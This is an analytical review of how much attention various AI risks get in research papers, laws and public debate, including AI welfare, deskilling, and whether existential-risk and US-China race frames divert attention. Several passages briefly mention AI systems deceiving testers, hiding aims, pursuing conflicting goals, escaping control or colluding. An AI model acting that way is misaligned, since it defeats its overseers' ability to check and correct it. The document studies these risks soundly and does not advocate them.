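A company could also study persuasion intensively and publish nothing. Strauss and colleagues think companies increasingly keep findings to themselves, and only the companies have full records of how people use their products. For outsiders, secret research is not much better than no research, but it needs a different remedy. Paying for more studies won't help much if researchers can't see the data, so Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to it.

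### Deskilling and addiction

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety but only ten were about cognitive or mental health. They looked in particular for papers on deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill by someone who lets AI do the work, and on addiction, the compulsive use of chatbots. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling published between 2022 and 2025.

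They didn't check the search by hand, but missed papers are unlikely to explain the low count. Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the total for 2025 would be only about 100, or 0.6 percent. Strauss and colleagues used different documents and search terms, and also found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots.

However, these numbers understate the research on both problems, and Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a good deal of it. One study found that doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to an AI assistant. Another followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. A survey of 529 people in Chinese online communities found that emotional attachment was the main predictor of addiction. The colonoscopy study appeared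 in a gastroenterology journal and the Chinese survey in a journal on technology and society, so a search of machine-learning conferences could not find them.

The gap is therefore mainly in computer science. This is useful to funders because psychologists and doctors can measure the harm but can't easily redesign the product. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest, for example, that engineers train assistants to ask users questions that make them think, instead of always giving a finished answer.

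They offer five reasons for the gap, which they say rest heavily on their own perception:

- Companies deal first with risks that the law already covers.
- Companies fix problems that would put off customers, and have little reason to make a product less absorbing.
- Hate speech is visible in a single reply, while a decline in someone's memory is not.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick, publishable progress.
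- Academics tend to follow the industry's lead.

The third and fourth reasons largely concern how hard a problem is to study. A tester can check a reply for hate speech in seconds but may have to follow a person for months to detect a lost skill. If this difficulty is the main obstacle, funding long studies could help more than new rules for companies.

### Laws and official reports

Other groups have counted what governments write about. In October 2025 the MIT AI Risk Repository published a pilot study with CSET that sorted more than 950 laws, standards and other governance documents into the repository's risk categories. The researchers tested five AI models against six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The three least covered risks were AI welfare and rights, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the economic and cultural devaluation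 of human effort.

In the larger collection that the MIT AI Risk Initiative now uses, the same three risks are still among the five least covered, along with concentration of power and environmental harm. Most of the documents are American, and many are proposals that may never become law. The model also tends to label a risk as covered when the document merely contains governance language. This error inflates coverage, so it casts more doubt on which risks are covered most than on which are covered least.

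"Governance failure" was among the most covered risks, but an older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warned readers not to use that finding because the model had misinterpreted the category. The current page again lists it among the most covered risks, without that specific warning.

Counting the documents that mention a risk also shows little about what they do about it. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws and other instruments on 29 risks. A document scored 0 if it didn't mention the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it included some measures and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average was 0.64, which is below the score for a mention. These are one person's scores, but the method can distinguish risks that many documents mention from risks that someone is required to address.

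For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of AI committees in 18 American states to compare the committees' concerns with research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. To represent that research, they used the 65 documents then in the AI Risk Repository, which come from a wider range of fields.

Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Someone compiling a list of AI risks tries to include everything, while a state committee also has to write about jobs, schools and better public services. One would therefore expect lower percentages in the state reports, but there were exceptions. For example, half of the state reports mentioned that AI can work less well for some groups of people than for others, compared with 17 percent of the risk documents.

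None of the 18 state reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48 percent of the risk documents. None mentioned AI welfare either, but only 3 percent of the risk documents do. If each state report had a 48 percent chance of mentioning conflicting goals, the probability that none did would be less than one in 100,000. With a 3 percent chance of mentioning AI welfare, that probability would be 58 percent (0.97^18). So the committees clearly cared less about losing control of AI than the people who compile lists of risks did, but these figures are not enough to tell whether they also cared less about AI welfare.

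### Two literatures that rarely meet

A problem can also receive little attention because it falls between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study how capable systems could fail, be misused or escape control, while ethics researchers mostly study harms such as discrimination by systems already in use.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences. Facial recognition and ways for people to challenge automated decisions appeared almost only in ethics papers. Backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, were a safety topic. Both fields worked on transparency, the quality of tests and weak governance.

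An AI model then scored how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns, and 95.4 percent hardly did so at all. Some of this separation is reasonable, since a paper on fairer credit scoring has no particular need to discuss runaway AI. Of the other 163 papers, 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 tried to combine them and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Only six dealt with the danger that AI systems might be safe individually but unsafe together. Safety researchers do study collusion between AI systems, so the subject is being studied, but rarely in work that connects the two fields.

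The scores are somewhat unreliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was initially 0.48 on how much a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 on how well it combined the two. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which made the check less independent.

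In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences, which they selected using keywords and a language model. They reported that 83.1 percent of links between co-authors were within one field, either safety or ethics. But they also classed 51 percent of authors with at least two papers as "mixed", meaning that their work matched keywords from both fields.

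These two results seem to conflict, probably because of how the first was calculated. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers. Combining them yields exactly 83.1 percent if links involving mixed authors are left out. The headline figure therefore seems to cover only the half of the authors who keep to one field, and the community as a whole is probably less divided. The study also excluded preprints (papers released before peer review), where much recent safety research appears.

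### Where the counts agree and where they conflict

The two studies of official documents used the same categories, so their results can be compared directly. The percentages in this table come from Migineishvili and colleagues, and the last column comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current figures.

| Risk | Risk documents that mention it | State reports that mention it | Coverage in laws and other governance documents |
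|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% | Among the five highest |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 0% | Neither high nor low |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 16% | Among the five lowest |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% | Among the five lowest |
| Devaluation of human effort | 35% | 11% | Among the five lowest |
| Several AI systems interacting | 3% | 0% | Among the five lowest |
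| AI welfare and rights | 3% | 0% | Among the five lowest |

AI welfare and interacting AI systems are rarely discussed anywhere. People who compile lists of AI risks fairly often mention concentration of power, environmental harm and the devaluation of human effort, but officials seldom do. Adding these three risks to another list would probably achieve little. Someone who wants action on them might do better to draft a law or explain to officials what one could contain.

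Counts of research papers sometimes seem to contradict each other. Strauss and colleagues describe misinformation as a research gap, whereas Chalkidis and Søgaard found that "information hazards" were one of the two main safety topics at AI conferences. Their category included any paper on whether models are factual or truthful. Strauss and colleagues counted hallucinations separately and reserved "misinformation" for papers that mentioned misinformation, disinformation, spam or phishing. Two funders who each read a different one of these studies could reach opposite conclusions.

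Strauss and colleagues found that companies had largely left research on bias to universities, while Chalkidis and Søgaard found that discrimination had always been a main concern in companies' technical documents. Both findings can be true, because a company can run a standard test for bias before every release and report the result without publishing new research on bias.

### Problems without a category

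A count cannot include a problem that has no category. The AI Risk Repository had 23 categories of risk when MIT launched it in 2024, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*. The March 2025 version, which Migineishvili and colleagues used, had 24. Under the earlier version, a document that dealt only with the added risk would have been counted in another category or not at all.

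A set of categories is therefore a frame, because it determines what the count can reveal. Strauss and colleagues divided research into work on models before release and work on products in use. This division is natural for people who think most harm comes from how companies sell AI and how customers use it. Someone more worried about a model that hides its aims might instead ask which safety methods still work when a model tries to deceive its testers, and would then find different gaps in the same papers.

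Even within one classification scheme, the rules for sorting papers affect how much research a topic appears to receive. Strauss and colleagues gave each safety paper a single category, and several papers on persuasion and sycophancy ended up under alignment and other headings. The eight categories therefore understated the amount of research on risks after release, which Strauss and colleagues noticed and addressed by counting such papers separately.

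A partial solution is to sort the same papers with two schemes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed risks and remedies for ethics and for safety, then labelled every paper from the combined list. Even among papers that ignored the other field, 17 percent of the labels on ethics papers and 28 percent of those on safety papers came from the other field's list. Researchers who never cite each other are evidently working on some of the same problems under different names. But a problem that neither field has named would still be missing from both lists. Setting aside documents that fit no category and having someone read them from time to time may help.

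### From low coverage to neglect

A neglected problem receives little work relative to its importance, but a count measures only the amount of work. Coverage can be low because a problem is small, because nobody knows how to study it, or because the research is in journals that the search didn't include. The MIT AI Risk Initiative adds that laws may give a topic little coverage because it is too new or doesn't correspond to anything regulators already deal with.

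The CSET pilot also sorted documents by industry. Real estate was among the least covered, as was accommodation and food services. Hotels and restaurants may need few rules specifically about AI, since existing consumer law already covers much of what could go wrong. In real estate, software that screens tenants could unfairly deny many people a home. The case for calling real estate neglected is therefore stronger, but it depends on evidence about what happens to tenants, which a count of laws doesn't provide.

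*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a tool that provides some of the missing information. For each of the 24 categories, it shows risks from the research literature alongside recorded incidents and governance documents. Many incidents and few laws together are stronger evidence that a risk is neglected than few laws alone. Michaels and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers too directly, partly because each incident appears under only one area of risk even when it involves several.

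Incident records also over-represent sudden, visible harms. A car crash makes the news, but a doctor who slowly loses a skill probably doesn't, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet can't be in the database. For risks like these, people still have to estimate how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.

### AI welfare as a test case

AI welfare concerns whether AI systems could have morally significant experiences or interests, and how people should treat them if so. It is among the least covered risks in both studies of official documents. But Strauss and colleagues have no category for it, and they cite companies' work on model consciousness as a sign of too much attention to speculative dangers. Chalkidis and Søgaard complain that some models can end a conversation to protect their own supposed welfare, while no similar measure protects users.

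AI welfare also doesn't fit the usual headings. The *AI Governance Map* contrasted risks to "model safety" with "human centered" risks and put AI welfare in the second group, although it is the only risk in the scheme whose possible victims aren't human.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, to take effect in November. *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, a Business Standard report that month, explained that the ban covers only extreme cases and that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban applies to a very large number of conversations, but it would barely affect the MIT figures because they are based mostly on documents from the American government.

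Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If so, there is no welfare to protect, and lawmakers are right to ignore the subject. In December, TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* that Suleyman also thinks models will become very hard to control if companies teach them during training that their welfare matters. On this view, some work on AI welfare would be harmful even if there were very little of it.

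The second objection is about what companies teach their models, so it doesn't count against most research. A scientist can investigate whether a model's statements about its feelings correspond to anything inside it without training the model to value its own welfare. Such research might also help settle the first objection, though researchers haven't agreed on a test for machine consciousness.

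People who agree on every number in the table could still disagree about whether research on AI suffering is neglected. Someone as confident as Suleyman would spend nothing on it and would not call it neglected. But a person who sees even a 1 percent chance that AI systems can suffer might think far too few people are studying it, given how many copies of these systems are running.

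## Does a dominant frame divert attention from other problems?

Some critics think that one way of seeing AI has crowded out the others. They have said this most often about existential risk, arguing that talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Others make a similar complaint about the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. The argument has four premises:

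1. One frame dominates.
2. The attention at stake is limited, so more for one problem means less for another.
3. The frame itself moves that attention, rather than something else that happened at the same time.
4. The problems that lost attention deserved it more.

A dominant frame diverts attention from other problems only if attention is limited and the frame itself caused the shift. Even then, the shift does some good if the displaced problems mattered less than the ones that gained attention.

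"Attention" can also mean several things, and some are more limited than others. Public concern is the least limited, since a person can worry about unemployment and extinction on the same day. Officials' time is much more limited, because a parliament has only so many sitting days. Any one researcher has a fixed number of hours, though a field can recruit more people. A foundation has a fixed annual budget, but a new subject can bring in donors who would have given nothing to the old one. A dominant frame can therefore divert attention from other problems in parliamentary hearings without doing so in opinion polls.

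### The charge against existential risk

In May 2023, many leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A month later, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints. The first is that doomsday talk encourages countries to compete over AI, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

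Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science* the same year. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) cites it to support the view that discussion of AI safety had narrowed to existential risk. Lazar, a philosopher, wanted to broaden the field rather than abolish it. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting that he helped organise for safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability.

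Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They said that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres. This is a good argument against treating extinction as imminent, but a much weaker one against someone who expects the danger in ten years and thinks preparing for it will take that long.

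Swoboda and colleagues tried to put the charge in its most precise form. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the researchers thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk, because it excited investors and frightened other people at about the same time. Executives have also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy,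 usually by playing risks down.

Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the charge was largely unsupported, though they allowed for some trade-offs. For instance, a company might reduce bias by cleaning its training data, which could do nothing about existential risk. Some of their evidence is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, they cite Google's withdrawal of an image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. But a company can react quickly to an embarrassing product and still prefer officials to talk about the distant future. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

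### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would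 be.

| Effect of existential headlines on people's ratings | First measured | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

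Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would probably turn up a few effects by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the eight figures were clearly different from zero: both effects on existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm. So the headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more worried about AI's immediate harms.

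The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, with a corrected p-value of 0.051. It was probably a fluke, because Study 3 found a small effect in the opposite direction. Study 3 had 4,800 participants to Study 2's 3,000, and each of them rated every statement instead of a random selection.

This is good evidence about public concern, but weak evidence about what happens to research. Participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a doctoral student has to choose one thesis topic. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas a researcher may spend years among colleagues, reviewers and funders who share a frame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

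Existential risk doesn't dominate public concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents considered AI in general less important than problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. When the researchers tested messages about AI on another 1,063 people, the ones about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and want the public to demand regulation, so they had good reason to find out which messages work.

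### Officials, donors and search data

In December 2023, Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, collected some of the first data on whether concern about existential risk had drawn attention or resources away from people who work on present harms. He looked at policy, grants, Google searches and the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, and found little sign that it had.

The main American policy of the period was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that talk of existential harms diverts resources and lawmakers' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later supports her warning better. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential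 risk. The organisers said existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* points out that a document can mention civil rights and labour but reserve its strongest measures for other issues. For example, the order required only developers of very large models to report training runs. Grunewald's list of topics couldn't show which topics received the strongest measures.

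Grants to AI ethics groups mostly grew. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, but they set no timetable. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, though, so the August one may reflect opinions formed before the extinction statement.

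Grunewald used the search data to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 topics, people and organisations. He couldn't distinguish ten of the effects from zero. Greater interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches for copyright and AI ethics, and to increase searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. He considered this weak evidence because his model left out other things that could have affected searches for both existential risk and these subjects.

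These figures are now three years old, and newer evidence about officials is mixed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee repeated the charge, warning that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. None of the 18 American state reports that Migineishvili and colleagues read mentioned AI pursuing its own goals.

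By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy and copyright in 2026. This is the clearest case of one set of problems replacing another in a document for officials, though officials could still read about those subjects elsewhere.

### Whether worries about AI reinforce each other

Concern about one danger can also increase concern about others. A driver who reads that a car's brakes might fail may start to worry about its airbags too. The +0.18 in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment is a small example. Swoboda and colleagues expect a similar effect in politics, because the prospect of catastrophe strengthens the case for overseeing AI companies now.

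Narayanan, who had co-written the 2023 criticism of the extinction statement, came to a similar view. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He considered individuals and the coalitions that influence policy separately, and thought that neither had been distracted. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since the 2023 executive order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

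But the two concerns can compete over a single bill. In 2024, concern about present harms helped to defeat California's SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic ones. It would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it while signing several bills on deepfakes and other present harms. He argued that SB 1047 overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive, and that it could hold back Californian companies in the global market. A less ambitious law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

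### How much safety research is about extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined published papers, an indirect measure of research hours. They collected 383 papers by searching two large academic databases for work on safe, robust or aligned AI and following references from 11 influential papers.

They sorted these into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning unusual or corrupted data that can make a system fail. Other groups covered attacks that trick a model, and robots or software agents that try something dangerous while learning. The few papers that discussed existential risk directly were in the smallest group, "undesirable behavior", so existential risk doesn't dominate this literature.

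The method favours this result, however. The search term "robust" brings in many ordinary engineering papers, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept only those that gave the need for safe AI as a motive. Their search ended in November 2023, left out discussion forums and covered few preprints. They acknowledge that many of the people most worried about extinction publish on forums or as preprints.

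They also wrote that the focus on existential risk had "perhaps overshadowed" decades of engineering work. Their count suggests that the work continued but got less attention in public discussion. They worry that this could still do harm, because engineers who don't share the fear of extinction may feel that AI safety isn't for them, and people who reject the fear may resist safety measures in general.

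Even a complete count couldn't show what researchers would have done without the frame. Many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whose members also work on global health and pandemics. Without AI safety, some of them would have worked on malaria rather than facial recognition. The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues, who made one of the more careful arguments that the frame diverts attention, were worried about it drawing attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. They argued that attention is finite and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

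The trade-off is probably most direct inside AI companies. If a safety team of 20 people all work on alignment, none of them can study how a chatbot affects lonely users. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety papers were mostly about testing and alignment, but they suspected commercial incentives, so fear of extinction isn't the only possible reason for that focus.

### The idea of an AI race

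The idea of a race with China is more plausibly a dominant frame, at least in Washington. In July 2025, the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wanted to beat China by avoiding European-style regulation, and Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. The examples of Cruz and Schumer come from *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

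Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the race narrative from an actual race and thought both were dangerous. Either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict between countries more likely. They thought the talk of a race had some basis, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) went further and said that a race had long been under way.

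By 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had become much more critical of the AI race narrative. He concluded that the claim that China is racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) gives examples of companies using the race narrative. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. During the fight over SB 1047, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead.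 In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright for training data.

The article's author has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two aren't independent. But the article's main evidence about China is easy to check. China's most detailed national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The government also hasn't concentrated the country's chips in one place, as it would probably have to for a state-led attempt to build general intelligence.

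### The reply that the rivalry is real

China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence. Arbel and Tokson reject the race metaphor but report Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to learn from its models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race narrative is a fiction, but also lists signs of rivalry, such as a one-trillion-yuan investment plan by the Bank of China and Beijing's advice to AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

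These facts show that the two countries compete over AI, much as they compete over cars and batteries, but with higher military stakes. The facts don't show that China is rushing to build superintelligence, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found no obvious sign of this in its public statements or actions. They added that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

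Arbel and Tokson think an American lead has some value but wouldn't last. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads do last, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips. They also consider whether self-improving AI could make a small lead permanent, but doubt it would improve fast enough. People who expect self-improving AI to make a small lead permanent have a much stronger reason to talk about a race.

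### How the race idea takes attention from safety rules

Existential risk supposedly distracts officials by taking up their time. The charge against the race frame depends less on limited attention, because that frame makes safety rules seem to help a rival. A legislator with plenty of time for AI may still vote against testing requirements if they seem to help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and adds that the same argument reduces international initiatives to statements of principle.

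It is harder to tell how much difference the frame made. Newsom mentioned global competition when he vetoed SB 1047, but he had other reasons. Companies that dislike regulation would have opposed the bill without the China argument, and might have talked about jobs or innovation instead. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after defence companies had campaigned on the Chinese threat. But AI also became much more capable during those years, which would have interested the Pentagon anyway.

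Politicians have also used the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to keep China from reaching general intelligence first. Under President Trump, officials such as David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI systems should use American chips. In Entman's terms, the two administrations proposed different remedies for the same problem. Their shared definition of the problem still focused both administrations' concern on China's progress.

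### When a belief in a race comes true

Critics also argue that the race frame brings about the race it describes. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays from Cambridge whose contributors thought the frame was powerful less because it was accurate than because it could fulfil itself. Scholars of international relations call this mechanism a security dilemma. One country speeds up because it fears the other, the other sees this as a threat and speeds up too, and each can then point to the other as proof that it was right.

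Supporters of racing reply that China would race whatever America did, an argument described in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A small example shows what the two sides disagree about, using invented numbers for how well each country does.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country is careful** | 10 | 0 |
| **Country races** | 6 | 3 |

If a country is sure that its rival will be careful, it does better by being careful too (10 against 6). If it is sure the rival will race, it does better by racing (3 against 0). If it thinks the rival will race with probability *p*, being careful is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 3*p*. Racing is better when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. A campaign that raises a government's estimate from 40 to 70 percent can therefore start a race that neither country wanted.

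If racing against a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 6, racing is better whatever the rival does, and talk about a race doesn't change the choice. So whether such talk can be self-fulfilling depends on how much a country would gain by getting far ahead of a careful rival.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner rated that gain very high in 2024, partly because he thought a healthy lead would give America time to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues rate it much lower. They think a country that pulled ahead might provoke a war or lose control of its AI system, and they point out that nobody has explained how America would use its lead to make China accept American safety rules.

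Some evidence, mostly anecdotal, suggests that talk of an AI race is self-fulfilling. Transformer reports that when the AI Action Plan came out during a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said its first line made life harder for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. But Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, and China still doesn't appear to be racing towards superintelligence. The longer this remains true, the weaker the case that the talk creates the race. Rendall and colleagues may still be right that China could change course if convinced that America was racing in earnest.

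### The reverse charge

People who worry about advanced AI make the opposite accusation, that concern about present harms delayed work on catastrophic ones. Two replies to the *Nature* editorial make part of this case. *Nature and the machines*, by Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, argues that such an influential journal should have considered what would happen if it was wrong. Price repeated the criticism in *Big bang, low bar* in 2024. If *Nature* persuades people to ignore a real danger of extinction, the loss is enormous, so even a fairly small chance of error should have made the editors more careful.

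The opposite error also does harm. If governments spend years preparing for a catastrophe that was never going to happen, people whom a faulty system wrongly denies a loan or a hospital bed suffer for the mistake. Price's argument holds only if the chance of extinction is large enough to outweigh such losses, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

Present harms seem to dominate in several places. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones. American state committees hardly mentioned losing control of AI, and until recently very few people worked on governing advanced AI.

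It is much less clear that concern about present harms kept the field so small. It was probably small mainly because few people expected very capable AI soon. Without that concern, the civil rights lawyers who studied facial recognition in 2018 would not have been designing inspections for data centres instead. The two kinds of work also had mostly different donors. The Ford and MacArthur foundations supported AI ethics, while Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work on catastrophic risk. If Ford had not funded the Algorithmic Justice League, it would probably have given the money to another civil rights group.

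Some work on present harms may even have helped research on future systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that research on today's systems shares methods with research on future ones. For example, tools for explaining why a medical system misread a scan may also help researchers check whether a more powerful model is deceiving its testers.

The best evidence for the reverse charge, that concern about present harms delays action on catastrophic risks, is Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 in California. One reason he gave was that the bill neglected smaller models. A weaker state law took effect in 2026, so the veto delayed regulation in at least one state. But Newsom also cited competition, and industry lobbied hard against the bill, so concern about present harms explains at most part of the delay.

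Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction also complain that campaigns about bias made Republicans distrust anything called "AI safety". The AI Action Plan ordered officials to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks, which suggests a political backlash. But the backlash hurt people who work on present harms at least as much as those who fear extinction, so it is weak evidence that the first group gained attention at the second group's expense.

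The regressions discussed in Hoes and Gilardi's article test whether existential headlines reduce concern about immediate harms, so they don't settle whether a dominant frame diverts attention from other problems. The opposite comparison, whether headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about existential risks, would be worth reporting as prominently, since one group in each experiment read only about immediate harms.

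### A verdict on each premise

Some settings do have a dominant frame. National politicians in both US parties assume that the country is in a race with China. Existential risk took up a large share of the agenda at the 2023 summit, and it strongly influences the forums, fellowships and funders that Ahmed and colleagues studied. A young researcher who depends on that community could reasonably feel surrounded by it. But existential risk has never dominated public opinion or peer-reviewed research on AI safety.

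Officials, individual research teams and foundations with fixed budgets have limited attention. The public's attention is hardly limited. The field as a whole has limited attention in any one month, but much less so over several years, because AI governance has been growing quickly and has drawn in people and money from elsewhere.

The claim that the frame itself moves attention has the weakest support. The only direct experiments on existential risk found no consistent distraction, though they measured only opinions. There is plenty of evidence that lobbyists invoke the race with China, but little that this changes decisions. Researchers could test this by describing the same safety bill to legislative staff with and without a warning about China, and asking how they would advise their legislators to vote. To find out whether a frame diverts research hours, somebody would have to ask scientists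 who changed topic what they would otherwise have worked on.

Whether the displaced problems deserved more attention depends on how likely and how bad each harm is. Grunewald thought people should argue about this directly, because agreement on the risks would end most of the quarrel about distraction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly recommends judging every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits. The case for more attention is strongest for the safety rules that politicians rejected in the name of a race, since even people who want America to stay ahead have reason to want its systems to work safely. People who put the chance of extinction at one in a million will keep disagreeing with people who put it at one in ten about whether present harms or extinction deserves more attention, however well anyone measures where the attention went.

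## Working with several frames at once

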